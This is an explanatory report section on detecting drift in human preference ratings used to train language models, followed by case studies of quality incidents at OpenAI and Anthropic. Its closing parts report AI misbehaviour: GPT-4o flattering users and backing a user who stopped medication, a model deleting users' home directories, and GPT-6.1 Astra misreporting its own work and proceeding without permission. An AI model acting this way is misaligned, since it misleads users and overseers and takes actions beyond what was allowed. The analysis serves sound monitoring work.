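The formula has no time variable, so it treats preferences as fixed and any inconsistency as noise. Suppose people choose a short answer over a long one 73 percent of the time in the first half of a dataset, and the long one 73 percent of the time in the second half. A model fitted to all the data will estimate that each answer wins half the time, which implies that people don't care about length, even though they did in both halves.

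The time-varying version gives each response a reward r(x, a, t) that depends on when people compare it:

P(a ≻ a′ | x, t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t)).

There are too few comparisons at any one moment to estimate these rewards separately, so a method has to assume something about how fast they change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, assume a limit on the total change and give older comparisons less weight. Their method, NS-DPO, which they first released in 2024, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the model's own probabilities in place of the reward:

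r(x, a) = τ log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) + c(x).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, and τ controls how far π can move from π_ref. c(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the comparison. Training lowers the sum of −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)) over all comparisons, where a is the response the rater preferred.

NS-DPO multiplies each comparison's term in that sum by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the current time step, t is the time of the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison from step T−1 has a weight of 1, one from step T−15 has a weight of about 0.49, and one from step T−51 about 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

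Discounting older feedback wastes information if preferences haven't changed. For a simple average over 100 equally sized time steps, discounting with γ = 0.95 gives about the same precision as 39 fully weighted steps.

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on data with simulated drift. In one experiment, they used one reward model to choose the preferred responses before a change point and another to choose them afterwards. NS-DPO's advantage over standard methods was greatest when most preferences had reversed and the change came late, so that few comparisons reflected the new preferences. In such cases, its accuracy in predicting the new preferences was up to 20 percentage points higher. It performed as well as DPO when there was no drift.

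In another experiment, the preferences moved gradually from those of Americans in an opinion survey to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted more than 60 percent of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55 percent for the standard methods. Adding the time step to each prompt made little difference.

These results show that discounting helps when old data are misleading, but real preferences may not change so neatly. In some experiments, Son and colleagues also used the known change point to set γ, which an operator couldn't do. However, γ may not need to be exact, since accuracy in a small synthetic test was stable for values from 0.5 to 0.9.

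### Adapting to drift and detecting it

NS-DPO adapts to drift without detecting it. It gives the most weight to the latest feedback, whatever caused the change. If raters became careless last month, their votes from that month would count the most. If heavy users became a larger share of voters, the model would move towards their tastes.

Adapting is still essential when people's wishes really change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that a system that ignores feedback on its actions will keep making errors after a user's preferences switch. For example, if a user switches once between two options at a random time, a system that can't tell when this happened will be wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. If a system instead updates after its first error following each switch, its total errors grow only with the number of switches. But the proof assumes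 that feedback identifies the right action, which may not be true if the feedback itself has drifted.

Adapting to changed preferences also takes time. *PREFER* (2026) used simulations to test a system that personalises review summaries, and the system's estimates lagged behind the user's changing preferences. A detector gives the operator a chance to find out why feedback has changed before a model learns from it.

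### Rating the same items again

An anchor item is a fixed prompt and response, or pair of responses, that people rate again at intervals. Since the text is always the same, a change in the assistant can't affect the ratings. The operator can distinguish the other causes by varying who rates the anchors and which instructions they follow:

| Cause of the shift | Same raters, old instructions | Same raters, new instructions | Current raters, new instructions |
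|---|---|---|---|
| Different people respond | No change | No change | Change |
| The same people judge differently | Change | Change | Change |
| Instructions or interface change | No change | Change | Change |
| People see different responses | No change | No change | No change |

Several causes can act at once, and raters who have learned new instructions may find it hard to go back to the old ones.

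Suppose a company has 1,000 anchor pairs, each with an agreed better response. In January raters choose that response in 82 percent of pairs, and in June they choose it in 77 percent. If the two rounds were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.795 × 0.205 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) = 0.018,

where 0.795 is the average of the two rates. The fall of 0.05 is then about 2.8 standard errors (z = 2.8), which would happen by chance about once in 180 tests.

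But the rounds are not independent, because they use the same pairs. Some pairs are easy and almost everyone gets them right in both rounds, while others are hard in both. A paired test removes this shared variation by counting only the pairs whose verdict changed. Let b be the number of pairs that raters got right in January and wrong in June, and c the number that went the other way. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses

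z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The difference b − c must be 50, because the number of correct verdicts fell from 820 to 770. If b is 90 and c is 40, z is 4.4, which is much stronger evidence than the independent test provided. If the January and June verdicts were unrelated, b would be about 189 and c about 139, and z would be 2.8, as in the independent test. The paired test is therefore more sensitive whenever the same pairs tend to be easy or hard in both rounds.

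McNemar's test assumes that verdicts change independently. Suppose ten raters each judge 100 of the anchor pairs. If one rater gets tired, many verdicts can change together. The usual correction divides the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of verdicts per rater and ρ is the correlation between changes by the same rater. With n = 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is about 6, and z falls from 4.4 to 1.8. It is better to spread the anchors over many raters, which makes n smaller.

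An anchor's agreed answer can also go out of date, for example when the question is about the prime minister and an election brings in a new one. The operator needs to review these answers and include plenty of prompts whose answers don't depend on current events.

Hidden repeats are items that the same person rates twice without being told. The share of answers that change shows how noisy the person's judgments are, and the balance between changes in each direction shows whether their standard has moved. A rater who changes 10 answers from good to bad and 10 from bad to good is inconsistent, but their average rating hasn't drifted.

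A small number of repeats can miss a real shift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, including whether each was annoying. Each annotator also labelled 80 hidden repeats. The first gave the same label as before on 61 of them, and the second on 67. McNemar's test found no significant drift in how often either used "annoying", but the second annotator had changed only two labels to or from "annoying", too few for the exact test to give a p-value below 0.5. That annotator labelled two consecutive batches on different days, and their rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6 percent in the first batch to 10.0 percent in the second.

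The study showed items in random order so that drift would affect every group of papers about equally. A company can similarly mix responses from old and new models in each batch. A change in the raters' standards then affects the ratings of both models, and the comparison stays roughly fair.

### Control charts and old reward models

A control chart plots a rater's results over time and marks the range in which they normally fall. Suppose a rater approves 70 percent of responses on average and rates 100 in each batch. The standard deviation from chance alone is 4.6 percentage points, so limits of three standard deviations run from about 56 to 84 percent. A batch outside those limits prompts a check. With 200 raters and one batch a week, chance would cause about one false alarm every two weeks. A CUSUM for each rater would detect small, lasting shifts sooner.

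The same chart can track agreement on anchor items or the time a rater takes. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of tweets. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and the annotators gave the same label more times in a row. But they labelled tweets they agreed on at nearly the same speed as tweets they disagreed on. Faster work is therefore a reason to check quality, but only weak evidence that quality has fallen.

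Comparing raters' charts helps to identify the cause of a shift. If one rater's approval rate falls while others judging similar responses stay the same, the cause is probably that rater. If everyone's rate falls on the day the company issues new guidelines, the guidelines are the likely cause. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) advises managers to communicate changes to guidelines and track quality statistics. A dated record of those changes lets managers check whether a shift coincides with one.

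Another method is to train a reward model on old comparisons and test how well it predicts new ones. This needs no repeated items, so a company can use comparisons it already has. The company should compare the model's accuracy on new comparisons with its accuracy on old ones held back from training, because a reward model does better on data it was trained on.

A reward model's accuracy can fall even when preferences have not changed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a perfect reward model predicts only 73 percent of choices when the rewards differ by 1, and 62 percent when they differ by 0.5. If an assistant improves until its responses are almost as good as those of the assistant it is compared with, the choices between them become harder to predict.

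The operator can check the old reward model's probabilities against new human comparisons. Among new pairs for which the model gives one response a 73 percent chance of winning, that response should win about 73 percent of the time. If it wins only 60 percent, either preferences have changed or the model is inaccurate on the new responses. Running the model on anchor pairs, which it scores accurately, can help to show which. The operator can also train a second reward model on new comparisons and test whether its predictions differ from the old model's by more than the predictions of two models trained on random halves of the old data differ from each other.

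### How much people's judgments change

Repeat ratings of language model responses are rare, and the available samples are small. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses that used personal information about them with responses that did not. Ten participants returned three days later, judged 75 of the same pairs again, and preferred the same response in 51 of them (68 percent). They repeated their choice in 74 percent of pairs where they had first called one response much better, and in 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it would make sense for weak preferences to be less stable.

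*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study of moral choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. If someone does this at random 10 percent of the time, two of their answers to the same question will differ 18 percent of the time. People were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

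Some of the change built up over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). When they trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, errors for the least stable group of participants increased significantly with time in three of four tests. The sessions covered only two weeks, so they can't show how much preferences change over a year.

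Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated conversations with language models. They found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 136 of these (20 percent), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated a standard reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, meaning ratings from people with no real opinion. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Only one case seemed to reflect a genuine view that had not yet settled.

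The 44 cases don't show how often people change their ratings of identical text, because the researchers selected cases with large differences. The classification also depends on the researchers' reading of each case. A rating could differ for other reasons, such as the quality of the other responses a person had just seen. The results show inconsistency, but they don't establish drift because they don't show whether ratings tended to rise or fall over time.

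Inconsistent raters can still cause an average to drift. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. If the inconsistent group grew from 50 to 70 percent of raters, the average harm rating would fall by 2.6 points without any individual becoming more lenient. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so reweighting raters by age or politics probably wouldn't correct the drop. The company would need repeat ratings to find out who is inconsistent.

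Even an expert's judgments can shift over time. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the task after gaps of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly stable, but agreement between the labels was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes. Because the study covers only one person and an unusually interpretive task, it provides little evidence about how much other experts would vary.

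### Drift within a working session

Image labelling makes drift easier to measure, because each image has a correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examines CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small photographs of things such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was 95 percent, but the accuracy of eighteen workers fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of their session to the second. Other workers labelled the same images accurately, so the images didn't cause the drop.

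Those 18 workers are only 0.7 percent of the total. If every worker had a constant accuracy of 95 percent, chance alone would produce one or two drops this large, and more if workers were less accurate. Severe drift within a short session therefore seems rare on an easy task.

But the dataset's attention checks, which are easy questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, missed nine of the 18 cases. One worker passed nine of ten checks even though their accuracy briefly dropped to about 15 percent near the middle of the session.

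Experts' accuracy can also vary during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues used such patterns to improve systems that choose between a model's answer and an expert's. Their rule is to ask the expert when

P_t(expert is correct | x) ≥ max_y P(y | x).

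The system should ask an expert when the expert's current accuracy is higher than the model's probability for its best answer. If that probability is 85 percent, the system should ask an expert who is currently right 90 percent of the time, but not one whose accuracy has fallen to 80 percent. The system estimates the expert's current accuracy from recent cases where the correct answer later became known. In simulations with image labelling, chest X-rays and hate speech, this worked better than assuming that experts' accuracy never changes.

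All the experts in those experiments were simulated. For the X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of change from a study of radiologists' reports, but amplified it because the original drift was too small to affect which cases the system should send to the expert. The experiment therefore tests how the method handles strong drift, but leaves open whether radiologists drift enough for it to matter.

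The method also depends on learning the correct answer afterwards. A choice between two polite replies may have no correct answer, so the system couldn't tell a tired rater from one with unusual taste. It would have to rely on anchors and repeats, which measure consistency instead of accuracy.

### Raters who use AI themselves

A rater can also ask a chatbot which response is better. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of these, 100 had used crowd workers to collect written answers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed answers that came from language models. The true share was probably higher, since some use must go unnoticed. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

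The survey covered written answers, where the most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. AI use is harder to notice in preference data because a vote for response A has no writing style, so the operator has only timing and other records of behaviour to go on. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study that collected labels, told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text. Flagging copied text suits preference data because a rater would often have to paste both responses into a chatbot, but it won't catch someone who photographs the screen.

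If chatbots secretly supply more of the feedback attributed to people, the result could look like a change in public taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI judges chose responses that used personal information substantially more often than people did. Suppose people choose the personalised response in 45 percent of comparisons and a chatbot chooses it in 70 percent. If the share of votes that come from chatbots rises from 10 to 30 percent, support for personalised responses rises from 47.5 to 52.5 percent. A company collecting these votes would wrongly conclude that most people now want personalisation.

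Hidden repeats may not reveal which raters use chatbots, and could even make the problem worse. When Shvets had three AI models label the myths repeatedly, their labels were much more consistent from run to run than the human expert's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models' runs were close together in time. Still, a company that kept only its most consistent raters might keep the ones who use chatbots.

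A more direct check is to have several AI models rate the same items and see whether a rater's agreement with them suddenly increases. Agreement alone is weak evidence of AI use, since a careful person and a good model will often choose the same response. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a score for the information in workers' answers beyond what a language model could provide. The score doesn't require correct labels, so it could help track whether a pool of raters is still contributing human judgment.

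### Rater state bias

Raters who work under the same pressure might shift their preferences in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material, or other sustained stress, could change which responses raters reward. They predict that stressed raters would favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference ratings.

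A shift shared by many raters doesn't average out. If a fraction f of votes comes from raters affected by the shift, and it raises their chance of preferring a certain kind of response by δ, the overall preference rate rises by f × δ. With f = 20 percent and δ = 15 percentage points, a response that would have won 50 percent of comparisons wins 53 percent. Collecting more votes under the same conditions makes the estimate of 53 percent more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50.

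Training could then amplify the shift. Under the Bradley–Terry model, moving from 50 to 53 percent raises the difference in reward by ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. In theory, training multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response rather than the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the value Son and colleagues used for the equivalent setting, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so two responses that were equally likely would then have probabilities of 77 and 23 percent. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum, and the values of f and δ are only illustrations.

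Shared conditions also make a shift harder to measure. By the design-effect formula given earlier, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how a company could test the idea with its own records, by tracking what share of each rater's recent prompts were sensitive, how long their sessions lasted and how much time passed between judgments. The hypothesis predicts that preferences will shift as exposure increases, even after controlling for topic, model version and instructions. Stable preferences would count against it. Showing cause and effect would require an experiment, such as an ethically reviewed comparison of raters under neutral and stressful conditions.

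Outsiders rarely have such records, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study of model outputs. It would give 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, to three versions of the open model Tulu 3 from successive stages of training. Measures such as how soon a response offers validation would show whether the later versions are more emotionally supportive on distressing topics. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the raters caused it, because developers may deliberately train a model to be warmer. GPT-4o provided the preference labels for Tulu 3's new comparisons, so any effect of stressed human raters would have to be indirect. As its designers acknowledge, the pilot therefore tests the measures.

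### When a shift is a legitimate change of mind

A statistical test can show that ratings have changed, but not whether the new ratings are worse. If tired raters stop reading long responses, the company should discard or discount their later ratings. But if raters learn that a common piece of medical advice is dangerous and start rejecting it, their later ratings are better and the earlier ones are out of date.

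In the kidney study, people whose answers were relatively stable relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, or may have worked out which facts mattered most to them. Records of choices often fit both explanations, but an AI system should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second.

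The order of a person's repeated answers provides some evidence of whether their view changed or they were guessing. Suppose one person sees the same pair six times and answers A, A, A, B, B, B, while another answers A, B, A, B, B, A. Both chose A half the time, so a measure based on how often they gave their most common answer would rate them equally unstable. But the first person seems to have changed from one settled view to another, while the second seems to be guessing. Researchers can tell these cases apart by repeating items both within and between sessions. A lasting change could still come from a bad habit or a misunderstanding of new instructions.

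Ghafouri and colleagues list other signs of a genuine preference: it survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does and fits with their related views. A company could also show raters their old and new answers, without saying which is which, and ask which one they stand by and why. Someone who chose an answer because they overlooked a factual error in it will often say so. Explanations aren't always reliable, but Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't reveal why people changed, so some evidence of their reasons is necessary.

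Even a sincere change may be a poor guide for training. Users might come to prefer flattering responses, perhaps because the assistant has influenced their taste. Their votes would then accurately record what they like, but the company would still have to decide whether to give them more of it. When the company accepts a change, it should have people judge the anchor items again and record the new verdicts alongside the old ones. The new verdicts keep the detector from reporting a shift the company has already approved, and the old ones let later staff see how far the standard has moved.

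## What three incidents at AI companies show

Companies seldom publish enough about a fault in a deployed model for outsiders to work out which detector would have caught it, but three reports from OpenAI and Anthropic come close. In each case, people noticed that something was wrong while the company's main tests looked normal.

### A more flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes into an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened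 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the good evaluation and A/B test results and launched the update.

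The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of vote that training had rewarded. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 70 percent of flattering responses and 60 percent of frank ones. If training raises the share of flattering responses from 10 to 40 percent, approval rises from 61 to 64 percent. A CUSUM set to detect a fall in approval would raise an alarm only by chance. One set to detect a rise would raise an alarm, but the company would probably interpret the rise as an improvement.

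OpenAI found the problem quickly after the release by monitoring usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It didn't specify which signal led it to that conclusion. Late Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Users had been posting screenshots of the flattery, and one wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

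OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would announce subtle updates, which it had not done this time. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, which slows any detector that relies on it.

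### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

The GPT-4o update reached everyone who used the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the summer of 2025 that each affected only some requests. All three were in the software and settings that served Anthropic's models.

On August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.8 percent at first, began going to servers configured for much longer inputs, and users got worse responses. On August 25, a faulty setting on other servers occasionally made improbable tokens likely, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. At about the same time, a rewrite of the code that selects tokens exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed the rewrite had fixed the underlying cause.

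The misrouting got much worse after August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a run of bad responses while others saw nothing unusual.

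Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug, and deployed a fix for the misrouting on September 4. The fix didn't reach every platform until September 18. The bug that produced stray characters was easier to spot, but it still affected Sonnet 4 for about eight days.

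Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the score on a test that checks only the final result may barely change. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between models and platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to a routine traffic change.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones users had not submitted as feedback. A judge model could score such conversations without showing them to an engineer, but engineers usually need to see a failure before they can reproduce it.

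Anthropic later added checks for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method of selecting tokens, which is slightly less efficient. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working software from broken software. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, where they could catch errors such as the misrouting.

### How dilution hides a fault

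The misrouting was hard to detect from an average because it initially affected so few requests. Suppose an operator knows that the normal failure rate is p₀ and wants to detect a rise to p₁. For a single one-sided test with a 5 percent false alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, the number of labelled cases needed is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

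The number 1.645 comes from the 5 percent false alarm rate, and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of detection. If a fault raises the failure rate from p₀ to q in a share w of traffic, the overall rate rises only to

p₁ = p₀ + w(q − p₀).

Anthropic published the shares of traffic but not the failure rates, so the rates here are assumptions. Suppose that requests normally fail 10 percent of the time and that misrouting doubled this to 20 percent.

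| Share of requests misrouted | Overall failure rate | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.08% | about 870,000 |
| 16% | 11.6% | about 2,300 |
| 100% | 20% | about 70 |

The number of labelled cases needed to detect the fault grows roughly with the inverse square of the affected share, so halving that share about quadruples the number. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, where misrouting never exceeded 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, the operator would need about 17 million labelled cases. Repeated checks, or runs of bad responses to the same person, would raise these numbers.

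The bottom row suggests that testing each group of servers separately would help. If an operator has ten groups and divides the permitted false alarm rate among them, about 125 labelled cases from each group would be enough, or 1,250 in total. This works only if the operator records which server handled each request and the fault is confined to one group.

OpenAI did something similar in October 2025, when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. Tibo says engineers extended the feedback command so they could trace a complaint to the exact hardware behind it. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and trained models to predict hourly user retention from details such as the software version, server cluster and time of day. The evaluations showed slight performance problems on some older hardware, and the retention analysis gave this some support. OpenAI stopped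 using those machines.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic investigated another series of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic traced them to three changes in the product, none of which affected the API:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed only slightly lower intelligence and much less waiting |
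| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn, instead of once, after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | It happened only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| System prompt told the model to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Weeks of testing showed no decline |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off that many users disliked, so a better detector would not have prevented it. Anthropic explained the change in an in-product message and tried to make the setting more visible, but most users kept the new default. Fortune (2026) still reported on April 14 that Anthropic had made such changes "quietly". Users who missed or ignored the message would have noticed only that the assistant had become worse.

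The second change was a bug in a feature meant to make resumed sessions cheaper and faster. Once a session had been idle for an hour, Claude had less and less record of its earlier reasoning as it continued working, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

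The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in most final responses. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

A drop of this size is easy to miss. If an evaluation consists of independent tasks and the score falls from 80 to 77 percent, the same formula gives about 1,140 tasks to detect the fall, even if the old score is known exactly. A paired test, which runs the same tasks with and without the instruction, could reduce that number.

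Outside tests are often much smaller. In January 2026, users of the forum Hacker News discussed an apparent decline in a daily benchmark of Claude Code. Thariq, a Claude Code engineer, replied that the company had introduced a fault on January 26 and removed it on January 28. But a co-author of the coding test SWE-bench pointed out that the benchmark seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With 50 independent tasks and a true score of 80 percent, a day's result has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, nearly twice the drop that Anthropic later found.

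Users can also look for changes in their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a new setting hid the model's reasoning in the interface but did not reduce it.

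The order of tool calls doesn't depend on visible reasoning, so it is probably better evidence of a real shift, though a change in the kind of work could also affect it.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and it will release changes that might reduce the model's intelligence gradually, after a longer trial period. Gradual release limits the number of people a fault can harm, but it also makes the fault's effect on the overall average smaller. To detect a fault early, the company has to compare users who have the change with those who don't.

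### Which detectors could have raised an alarm

No company has published the data needed to test the detectors on these incidents, but the reports contain enough detail for a rough judgment:

| Method | GPT-4o update | Serving bugs, 2025 | Claude Code changes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of errors or thumbs-downs | No, users seemed to like the update | Very unlikely at 0.8% of requests, plausible at 16% | Possibly, but without identifying the cause |
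| Label-free test on responses | Yes, but OpenAI already knew the model had changed | Yes for stray characters, otherwise mainly server by server | Yes for shorter text, less likely for the deleted reasoning |
| Fixed test prompts | Yes, with the same drawback | Rarely at first | Only if sent through Claude Code |
| Behaviour or quality score for old and new versions | Yes, with a score for sycophancy | Only if the tests reached the faulty servers | Yes, with enough suitable tasks |

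For GPT-4o, a more sensitive statistical test would have helped little without a score for the right trait. Richter and colleagues' auditing test, for example, could have compared the old and new versions on a sycophancy score before the launch, but it might have found nothing with a toxicity score. The expert testers' vague unease was useful because nobody had to define the trait in advance, but it was also easy to overrule.

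The misrouting would have been hard to detect with fixed test prompts. A tester who sent one Sonnet 4 request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days in early August. Even at the 16 percent rate, only about four of the tester's 24 daily requests would have been misrouted. In 2026, the same tester would have detected nothing through the API, which was unaffected. Sending prompts through Claude Code could have revealed the lower effort and the shorter text, but the tester would have seen the effect of the deleted reasoning only after leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it.

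Some faults leave traces that an operator can count without a label or a judge. If stray Thai characters normally appear in one English response in a million and a bug raises this to one in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 responses would contain about ten cases instead of probably none. The deleted reasoning caused cache misses, which means the software had to process text again instead of reusing stored work. Anthropic believes these misses made users reach their usage limits faster. A control chart of cache misses in resumed sessions would probably have shown the bug within days. But someone has to think of the right quantity to count, and a subtle loss of quality may leave no such trace.

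User complaints were the only signal that changed in all three cases. They cover the whole product, including states that no test reaches, but they are hard to turn into a reliable detector. A news story or an angry post can prompt many similar complaints at once, and some people will report a decline when nothing has changed. Tibo's team attributed the Codex complaints to a combination of several small problems and gradual changes in use, after finding no single large fault. In both of Anthropic's investigations, complaints were more useful when they included specific examples that its engineers could try to reproduce.

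### Comparable reports

Later reports from OpenAI give more examples of faults that were clearer in a narrow count than in a broad average. During the Codex investigation, engineers found a subtle bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose. They later confirmed that it explained users' reports of the model switching languages mid-answer. OpenAI believes the bug affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions.

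OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's responses after the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. No evaluation had detected the increase. Staff found it when they checked the model for verbal tics, after users had complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check.

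OpenAI found the main source after GPT-5.4, when the habit became more frequent. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. During training, a reward meant to encourage that personality had also favoured metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to responses that didn't use the personality. As with GPT-4o, a reward signal had an unintended effect, but this time counting a single word within each personality was enough to locate the problem.

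A rare failure can be serious even when it doesn't show up in any average. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. It found that this happened most often when users ran Codex with full access and without its protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to redefine the computer's home directory as a temporary one, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Each such report deserves its own investigation, even when the overall error rate is stable.

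In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had got worse in two areas: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision is consistent with the company's promise after the GPT-4o update, but the promise may not have caused it.

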